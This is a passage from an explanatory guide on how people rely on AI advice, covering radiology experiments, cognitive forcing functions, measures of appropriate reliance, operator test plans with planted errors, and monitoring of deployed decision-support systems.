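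The main results cover two broad types of abnormality. The model ranked patients more accurately than 78 percent of the radiologists did. Its area under the curve was 0.85, and a statistical formula that combined its probabilities with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. Yet radiologists who saw the model's probabilities were no more accurate on average, and they took about 4 percent longer. Their estimates moved 18 percent closer to the model's, so they weren't ignoring it. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent, so they had useful information that the model lacked.

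The AI's probabilities helped when they indicated that a condition was very unlikely and did harm when they were in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes.

The first mistake was giving the machine's evidence too little weight. In the paper's formula, someone who combines evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 to both their own odds and the machine's evidence. The radiologists gave their own odds a weight of 0.88 and the machine's evidence a weight of 0.26. At that weight, evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by only 4^0.26, or about 1.4. This mistake alone can't explain the harm, because adjusting an estimate too little in the right direction still improves it.

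The second mistake was treating the model's probability as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray the radiologist had read. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates 40 percent, while the model gives 20 percent. That is twice the base rate, so if she treats it as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate. By the formula, she would reach 60 percent if she gave the model full weight, or 46 percent with the weights from the experiment. But the model's estimate already takes the shadow into account and is still lower than hers. If only 25 percent of past patients with this pair of estimates had the condition, she should lower her estimate.

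In this example, urging the radiologist to trust the model more would increase her error. The experiment suggests that such cases are common. In 22.5 percent of the assessments, treating the model's evidence as independent pointed in the wrong direction. Among these, seeing the AI's probability increased the average error by about 4 percentage points. The error fell by 9.5 points in the quarter of assessments where the theory predicted a gain and rose by about 3 points in the rest, so the average error across all assessments changed little.

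### Dividing the cases

Since the radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing the model's output, Agarwal and colleagues worked out which cases to give to the model alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who could see the model's probability. Their main example was airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient.

If missing a case costs less than $100, the model should decide for almost all patients. If it costs far more, radiologists should decide for about half, mostly without seeing the model's output. Compared with sending every patient to an unassisted radiologist, the most accurate division of patients between the model and radiologists reduced errors and saved $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

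A designer can apply the same method by grouping past cases into bands by the machine's score, then comparing the cost of errors and staff time under each arrangement within each band. In the radiology data, the model did better alone when it gave a high probability that nothing was wrong, and people did better when its estimate was uncertain.

The saving may be smaller in practice. The analysis covered one condition at a time, and a hospital saves no time by automating the check for one condition if a radiologist must still read the X-ray for others. Radiologists who know that they receive only the difficult cases may also judge them differently.

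Software can also combine the two estimates. The operator enters an estimate before seeing the machine's, and a formula fitted to past cases merges them. The formula accounts for evidence the two estimates share, without requiring the operator to calculate anything. However, operators who know how the formula works might exaggerate their estimates to get the result they want.

### Later evidence and a dispute

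Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists, using 15 diagnostic tasks instead of two. Average accuracy was 90.1 percent without the AI and 90.6 percent with it. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of calibration. This difference was not statistically clear under some other definitions. Calibration is therefore weak grounds for choosing who should have an AI assistant.

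In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) dispute the formula behind the radiologists' weights. They asked 377 people to estimate the chance that the person in a photograph was over 21. Participants then saw whether an AI classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimates. Under the odds formula, advice should barely change the estimate of someone who is nearly certain. Advice that triples the odds, for example, should raise an estimate of 2 percent to only about 6 percent. But participants revised their estimates most when the advice contradicted a confident estimate.

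A simpler rule captured 91 percent of the predictable variation in the averages, compared with 42 percent for the odds formula. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if it is already on the AI's side of 50 percent, and otherwise move 56 percent of the way to 50. For example, someone who put the chance of "over 21" at 10 percent and was told "more likely over 21" would move to about 32 percent. However, the odds formula fitted about a third of individuals better than a more flexible version of the rule did.

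This is a serious objection to treating 0.26 as a general measure of how people weigh AI advice. But these participants received a verdict without a probability, whereas the radiologists saw percentages. The objection also does not affect the case for dividing the work, because Agarwal and colleagues based it on the radiologists' measured performance, not on the formula.

Other medical studies have found mixed results when people and AI work together. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) found that radiologists supported by a model were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The number with well-calibrated confidence rose from 2 to 8 out of 11. The group was small, but the result shows that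 the failure in the chest X-ray experiment is not inevitable.

### When to show the machine's advice

Advice shown immediately can influence operators before they have formed their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. Asking for the operator's judgement first preserves an independent opinion. However, *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 specialists in rehabilitation medicine, argues that later advice makes any contradiction more obvious and can feel like a challenge to senior experts' authority. Operators might find it easier to change their first estimate if it is kept private.

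*Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested whether the order should depend on who is more likely to be right. In the main experiment, 289 people judged from five facts about a person whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They first judged 20 cases alone. The software used their answers to infer their decision rules, which they could correct, and then estimated how often those rules would succeed on cases similar to each new one. It compared this with the AI's calibrated confidence. The AI alone was right on 70 percent of the next 20 cases:

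| Help with the next 20 cases | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 72.1 percent |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0 percent |
| AI's answer, with both chances of being right | 75.8 percent |
| AI's answer first if the AI is likelier to be right, otherwise the person's | 76.7 percent |
| AI's answer hidden if the person is likelier to be right, with its explanation still shown | 75.4 percent |

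Only the changing order was clearly better than showing the AI's answer and confidence. Hiding the answer reduced over-reliance, but it also withheld correct advice from people whose own judgement was wrong. The method needs a record of each operator's decisions on similar cases. In this study, a quarter of the people who saw both chances said they ignored them. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

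### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think before they accept advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

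These obstacles, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, reduced over-reliance. When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48 percent of the time with an obstacle and 64 percent without one. People with an obstacle found the right ingredient in 27 percent of these cases, compared with 8 percent for those without one. But people with no AI found it in 49 percent of the same cases, so bad advice still did considerable harm. The experiment found no clear difference between the three obstacles.

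Across all the meals, people were correct 57 percent of the time with the obstacles and 56 percent without them. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient in about 67 percent of cases with an obstacle and 72 percent without one. If these rates held for an AI that was wrong only 10 percent of the time, the obstacles would lower overall accuracy by two to three percentage points. Forced reflection is therefore most useful when the machine is often wrong, or when following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

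The obstacles also take time and make the system less popular with users. A 30-second wait on each of 100 outputs adds 50 minutes to a shift. Participants found the system more complex with an obstacle, and when the advice was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained the most, but they were also the ones who clearly liked the obstacles less. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the obstacles only where they are likely to improve the decision. A designer could require operators to give their own answer first in uncertain cases with serious consequences, and skip this step in routine ones.

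### Delegating to an AI and switching to its answer

Letting a machine act before anyone checks its output is a different decision from accepting its answer after reading it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied both decisions in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using 24 quiz matches between mixed teams drawn from 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one kind of round, an agent could answer for its team without permission unless the players had muted it. In the other, the players agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer.

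Players decided whether to mute an agent mainly by its recent accuracy. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, but only 9 percent of the mutings came at the best time. Seventy-three percent came too late, often after the agent had lost the team points. Eighteen percent came too early, by about ten questions on average, so those teams went without help they could have used.

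In the second kind of round, the players' first answers were right 43 percent of the time and their final answers 82 percent. Choosing the better of the two agents every time would have given 78 percent. Players rarely gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one. They failed to adopt an agent's right answer more often, but this was also rare. The rate of such failures rose to 64.5 percent when one agent agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other had the right one.

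The players probably did better than the radiologists because they could often recognise a right answer once they saw it. A player who can't recall that nitrogen lies midway between boron and fluorine can check it in seconds, but a radiologist has no such way to check a 40 percent chance of disease. With practice, the players also became better at choosing between agents that disagreed, picking the right one 75 percent of the time by the end, up from 27 percent. The agents' confidence scores helped little with this choice because they were not comparable across agents.

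The size of the gain may not carry over to other work, because the question writers deliberately chose subjects on which people and AI have different strengths, and the agents used older models such as GPT-4.1. The results are better evidence for showing operators an answer they can verify, and for warning them that agreement with one machine is weak support if it tends to miss the same things they do.

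### Choosing an arrangement

No experiment has compared these arrangements across fast, slow, rare and routine decisions. The table applies the evidence above to each kind:

| Decision | Suggested arrangement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, with seconds to act | Show the advice at once, or let a well-tested machine act | The operator can't check it |
| Slow, with serious consequences | Record the operator's estimate, then show the machine's probability and inputs | The operator defends the first estimate |
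| Rare | Have two people judge separately, then use the machine to suggest what they missed | Too few past cases to test the machine or the people |
| Routine | Let the machine decide in the score bands where it does better alone, and people decide the rest | The machine gets worse unnoticed |

Advice on request suits experts who need help only occasionally and can judge when they need it. It is a poor safeguard against serious mistakes, because an operator who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask. To catch these mistakes, the system can withhold its estimate until the operator has answered, then interrupt only if its estimate differs greatly from the operator's answer.

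A decision can belong to more than one row. A fire in a control room, for example, is both rare and fast. It leaves no time for two separate opinions, so the designer has to settle the response in advance.

### When to remove the human step

Some people who approve a machine's decisions lack the time, evidence or authority to change them. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 routine cases and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer with five seconds per case catches two of the errors but also changes 1 percent of the 980 correct decisions. This adds about ten errors, so the total rises from 20 to about 28. Managers may also drop other safeguards because they believe someone is checking.

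A reviewer who claims to be sceptical may not be much protection either. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, describe an experiment in which an AI's errors reduced people's stated trust in it more than their reliance on it.

Removing such a step is safer when the machine's error rate is acceptable without it and someone can find and reverse the remaining mistakes. The law may still require human oversight for high-risk uses. If the designer can remove the step, the reviewer's time is better spent judging a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's answers. This shows whether the machine is getting worse. It also gives people practice, which matters because studies have found signs of lost skill among doctors who use AI during colonoscopies, according to Medical Economics.

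If a machine makes too many serious errors to work alone, adding a reviewer in name only doesn't make it safe. The designer should give the reviewer enough time and evidence to change the outcome, or stop using the machine for that decision. A soldier with three seconds to approve a strike can't meaningfully check a target that the machine rates as 59 percent likely to be a threat. Removing him wouldn't help, because the system would still target harmless people in 41 of 100 such cases. The application should not offer a strike at that score.

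## Testing the design with operators

Suppose a machine gives advice on 200 cases, each with two possible answers, and is right in 160 of them. Two groups of operators use it:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the machine when it was right (160 cases) | 150 | 128 |
| Followed the machine when it was wrong (40 cases) | 10 | 32 |
| Agreed with the machine | 80 percent | 80 percent |
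| Gave the right answer | 90 percent | 68 percent |

Both groups agree with the machine 80 percent of the time, which is also how often it is right. But Group B is as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice. Its operators would be right more often, 80 percent of the time, if they accepted every answer without reading it. A designer who looked only at agreement might conclude that both groups trust the machine the right amount.

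### Why trust surveys are weak evidence

Asking operators how much they trust the machine doesn't solve this problem. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on the correlation between people's trust in automation and how much they depend on it, and found that it was quite low on average. In an experiment reported in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the automation became more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. People's dependence on its advice rose and fell with its reliability, but their trust ratings did not change.

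Trust ratings partly predict how often people follow an AI system's recommendations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between the two, so trust accounted for about 18 percent of the variation. But even a perfect correlation would not show whether people follow the system in the right cases. Low trust can also be useful. People who used the evidence more tended to trust the system less, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

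### Measures of appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. By this definition, Group A over-relied in 10 of 40 cases and Group B in 32.

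The traditional view separates the two groups, but it doesn't show whether the machine changed anyone's mind. To find that out, the tester has to ask for an answer before showing the advice. Suppose both groups did this and were right in 152 of the 200 cases:

| First answer | Machine's advice | Cases | Group A right at the end | Group B right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 | 120 |
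| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 32 | 30 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Another ten experiments used the appropriateness view, which counts only cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that if the two already agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine. Relative AI reliance, the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the machine was right, is 75 percent for Group A and 20 percent for Group B. Relative self-reliance, the share of right first answers that people kept when the machine was wrong, is 94 percent for Group A and 25 percent for Group B. The advice reduced Group B's total of right answers by 16.

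The appropriateness view leaves out the eight cases in which the operator and the machine made the same mistake. The traditional view counts those cases as over-reliance by Group A, although the operators had already given the wrong answer. Neither approach is ideal, because a shared mistake can still harm a patient, so designers should report shared mistakes separately. The other two experiments used the dominance view, which covers every combination and classes the machine's influence as beneficial or detrimental. Its labels can be confusing, because someone who rightly switches to the machine's answer is labelled as showing "beneficial over-reliance".

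These measures have several weaknesses. Asking operators for an answer before they see the output changes the task, since this is one of the methods Buçinca and colleagues used to reduce over-reliance. If operators will normally see the output at once, the designer also needs to test a group that works that way. The results can also depend on very few cases. If the machine is right 98 percent of the time, 200 cases will include only about four errors, and relative self-reliance excludes any that the operator also got wrong at first. The measures also treat a missed infection and a needless check as equally serious.

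The experiments were also unlike most operators' work. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 tested lay people or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most tasks had one right answer, so the measures are hard to apply to a written answer that is partly right.

Good reliance also doesn't guarantee good results. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two hypothetical people using an AI that is right 10 percent of the time. Both can always tell whether it is right, and they solve the problem themselves when it is wrong. One is right 80 percent of the time alone and the other 50 percent, so with the AI they reach 82 and 55 percent. Their results differ widely even though they rely on the AI equally well, so a test should always report final accuracy too.

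### Separating two causes of lost accuracy

Operators can lose accuracy by following the machine too often or too rarely overall, or by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure the two losses separately.

The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the final decision follows the machine. In the example, the first answer and the machine's advice disagree in 72 cases in each group. Both groups follow the machine in 32 of these cases, a reliance level of 44 percent, but the machine is right in 30 of the 32 cases for Group A and in eight for Group B.

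The method then compares the groups with an ideal decision maker, who has the same information and chooses between the operator's first answer and the machine's. Suppose she can always tell which is right. She would follow the machine in 40 of the 72 disagreements and get 192 cases right, all except the eight that the operator and the machine both got wrong. If she had to follow the machine in exactly 32 disagreements, as the two groups did, she would choose 32 of the 40 where it is right. She would get the other eight wrong, for a total of 184 right.

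| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 180 | 136 |
| Lost through the wrong reliance level (192 − 184) | 8 | 8 |
| Lost by following the machine in the wrong cases | 4 | 48 |

Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the most that the operator and machine together could gain over the better of the two working alone, which is 192 − 160, or 32 cases. They also measure losses in points or money, so a designer can give a missed infection more weight than a needless check.

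The two losses need different remedies. Telling operators how accurate the machine is might help both groups recover some of the eight cases. It would do little to recover Group B's other 48 cases, because those operators need help recognising when the machine is likely to be wrong.

Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and others suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI's advice too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the advice on the wrong questions.

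In another reanalysed experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of their judgments would barely have beaten the AI alone, so the experiment could not have shown that people added much, whatever display they used. Designers should estimate the most that operators could add before recruiting them for a test.

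The ideal is hard to estimate when every case is different. The example treats every outcome as predictable, which gives an upper limit that real operators could probably never reach. Guo and colleagues also estimate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and checking the results on data they held back. Their conclusions were the same with either limit.

### Judging a decision by what the operator knew

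Under most of these measures, reliance is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* objects to this with an example of two identical loan applications. The AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by the outcome, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. The paper proposes calling reliance appropriate when the operator follows the machine in cases where it is expected to do better than the operator.

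Judging decisions by their outcomes is especially misleading for rare events. Suppose two nurses each receive 100 sepsis alerts with a calibrated score of 8 percent, at the hospital where one early treatment is worth 19 needless checks. One nurse checks every patient and finds eight with sepsis. The other dismisses every alert. Judged by outcomes, the first nurse was right 8 times and the second 92 times. But by the hospital's values, the eight early treatments were worth 152 needless checks and required only 92, a net gain of 60, while dismissing the alerts gained nothing.

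Before operators see the test cases, the designer should decide the best action for each one from the information available at the time of the decision. For the alerts, the designer compares the score with the 5 percent threshold. If operators may have evidence of their own, they can record it as they work, and reviewers who don't know the outcome can then judge whether the decision was reasonable.

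Outcomes over many cases are still useful for checking the score. If only one of 100 alerts scored at 8 percent turns out to be sepsis, the score is probably too high, and any assessment of the nurses that relies on it is probably wrong too.

### A test plan

The safest first test is a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but operators can't see its outputs. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, a silent trial can test accuracy on incoming cases, technical reliability, delays and possible failures, but it can't show whether the system saves staff time. A British hospital project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* ran an AI system this way, then used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents.

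A silent trial also shows how many alerts each operator would have received. It has to last long enough to include the events that matter. For a condition that affects 2 percent of patients, finding 100 cases takes about 5,000 patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which noted that silent trials in healthcare lack formal guidance. The team should therefore write down in advance what would count as a pass.

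Next, operators use the display in a simulation while doing their other usual work, such as answering calls and keeping records. One session should replay an ordinary hour and another the worst hour on record, because a display that works well with two alerts in ten minutes may fail with 50.

#### Planting errors

Real machine errors may be too rare to test how operators respond to them, so the designer may have to add some to the simulation. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 percent of two-point errors and 55 percent of four-point errors, so a test needs errors of several sizes.

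The test also needs plenty of correct outputs, because an operator who rejects everything will catch every error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as signal detection, the task of telling a real signal from noise. The share of errors an operator catches means little without the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs the operator rejects.

Operators may notice an error without acting on it. The experts in *EduPanel* changed 21 percent of their ratings when the AI's rating was wrong and 17 percent when it was right. For each error, the designer should record separately whether operators noticed it and what they did next.

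The order of the errors matters too. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, and one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but it suggests that an obvious error makes people more careful only briefly. A test with an error every few minutes could therefore make operators look more watchful than they will be at work.

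It is better to keep errors about as rare as they will be in use and to test more people. If the machine is wrong 5 percent of the time, an operator who sees 40 outputs should see about two errors. Thirty operators would provide about 60 chances to catch an error, enough to measure a catch rate of 44 percent to within about 13 points. The estimate would be somewhat less precise if the same people tend to miss both errors.

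#### Comparing the display with simpler ones

The designer should compare the full display with current practice and with a plain display that shows the same data without the machine's score. If operators do as well with the plain display, the score isn't worth the attention it takes.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes such a comparison. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 nurses each rated their concern about ten patients. They always saw vital signs and laboratory results, and in some conditions they also saw an AI's percentage prediction, its notes on the data, or both. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent. The most inaccurate ones made it worse by more than 100 percent, even when the notes did not support the prediction.

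Most participants were students, so the size of the effect may differ on a ward. But the experiment shows why a test needs both a plain display and a machine that is sometimes badly wrong. If all the predictions had been accurate, the percentage would have looked like a clear improvement. The researchers recommend testing how people respond to good, mediocre and poor machine performance.

Each operator should use all the displays on different cases of similar difficulty, in an order that varies between operators. Otherwise, practice or easier cases could explain any differences between the displays.

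#### What to measure

The most important result is the share of events that operators missed or acted on too late, including events the machine missed. The designer also needs to know how many needless actions operators took and how much time passed between the first visible sign of an event and the right response. For workload, operators can complete the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on factors such as mental demand and effort. The designer should also count the other tasks that operators left undone.

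Confidence and speed are weaker measures. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that both can rise without a meaningful gain in accuracy. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although they may have spent some of the extra time on the repair itself. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished the tasks where participants fixed the defect from those where they missed it, so most designers can do without such sensors.

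The team should set the pass criteria before the test. A reasonable rule is that operators with the full display must miss no more events in the worst hour than operators with the plain one, even when the machine makes mistakes. If the display fails only when the machine is wrong, either operators need better evidence for checking the machine's output or the designer should remove the score.

### What to watch after release

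A simulation can't show how operators will behave after months of use, so the designer has to keep measuring. *TRIAGE* recommends studying whether a system causes alert fatigue or overloads staff, as well as whether it improves decisions. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in routine practice. The triggers below therefore come from the limits that the designer set earlier:

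| Measure | Result that should trigger a change | Change to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per operator, in an average hour and the worst one | More than the attention budget allows | Group or reroute alerts, or raise the threshold |
| Positive predictive value | Clearly lower than in the silent trial | Check the base rate and inputs, then reset the threshold |
| Override reasons | One reason becomes much more common, or reviewers find true alerts among the overrides | Fix the cause, such as alerts about patients already in treatment |
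| Calibration at each site | A gap too large to be luck and large enough to change a decision | Recalibrate the score, or hide it until someone has |
| Time to respond to true alerts | Help would arrive too late | Cut other alerts, or change who receives these |
| Events without an alert | More than the silent trial predicted | Check for missing data, then lower the threshold |

Chance alone will sometimes produce a bad result. If 14 percent of alerts were true in the silent trial and staff receive 500 alerts a week, they should expect about 70 true ones, with a standard error of about eight. The probability of fewer than 55 is about 2 percent, so a team that checks every week will see such a result about once a year even if nothing has changed. The team should therefore investigate after one low week, and after a second it should make a change unless it has found a harmless explanation.

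Staff should respond to some failures without waiting for another week of data. If the system stops receiving a sensor's readings, or misses a patient whose condition was obvious from the data, they should be able to switch to the plain display at once. Each shift needs someone with the authority to do this, and operators need enough practice to work without the score.

### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

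All these tests require someone to first define the question, the options and what counts as a good result. Benk and Sokol therefore object to calibrated trust as an aim for "large-world" problems, where the goals and options are unclear.

Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels of decision: choosing an option, choosing how to decide, and working out the goals and options. Relying on a machine is one way to decide, as is following a rule or taking small steps. A test of reliance can show whether the machine deserved the operator's trust, but not whether the operator should have been answering that question. The machine may also change what its user wants, which leaves no fixed standard for judging its advice. Benk and Sokol make the same objection to Guo and colleagues' method, which they say works only when the decision problem is already settled.

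The tests do have the limitation raised in the objection, because a test of the drone application wouldn't show that the soldiers should have taken another trail.

Staff in control rooms and hospitals can check many outputs against what happened, such as whether a tank overflowed or a patient had sepsis. An operator who trusts those outputs too much or too little will make avoidable mistakes. Open-ended decisions also contain smaller questions that can be checked. In Benk and Sokol's example, a hiker still has to judge whether the tool is right about which path is shorter. Calibrated trust is therefore a sound aim for each output, but it isn't enough to ensure a good decision overall.

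Benk and Sokol would rather have people and AI systems work out the uncertainties of a decision together. They report no experiment showing that this leads to better choices, and they admit that it is difficult to judge a decision by its process. For example, few people would call a hiker's choice a success if it ended in a head injury, however well she had reasoned.

A designer can test whether a display narrows operators' choices by including cases where the best action isn't on the screen. For example, a pharmacy agent might correctly report that a ward is running out of insulin and suggest an urgent order, when the quickest solution is to borrow some from the ward next door. The designer can compare how many managers think of borrowing when they see the agent's suggestion with how many do when they see only the stock figures. If fewer think of it when they see the suggestion, the display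 is narrowing their choices, even if every figure on it is right.
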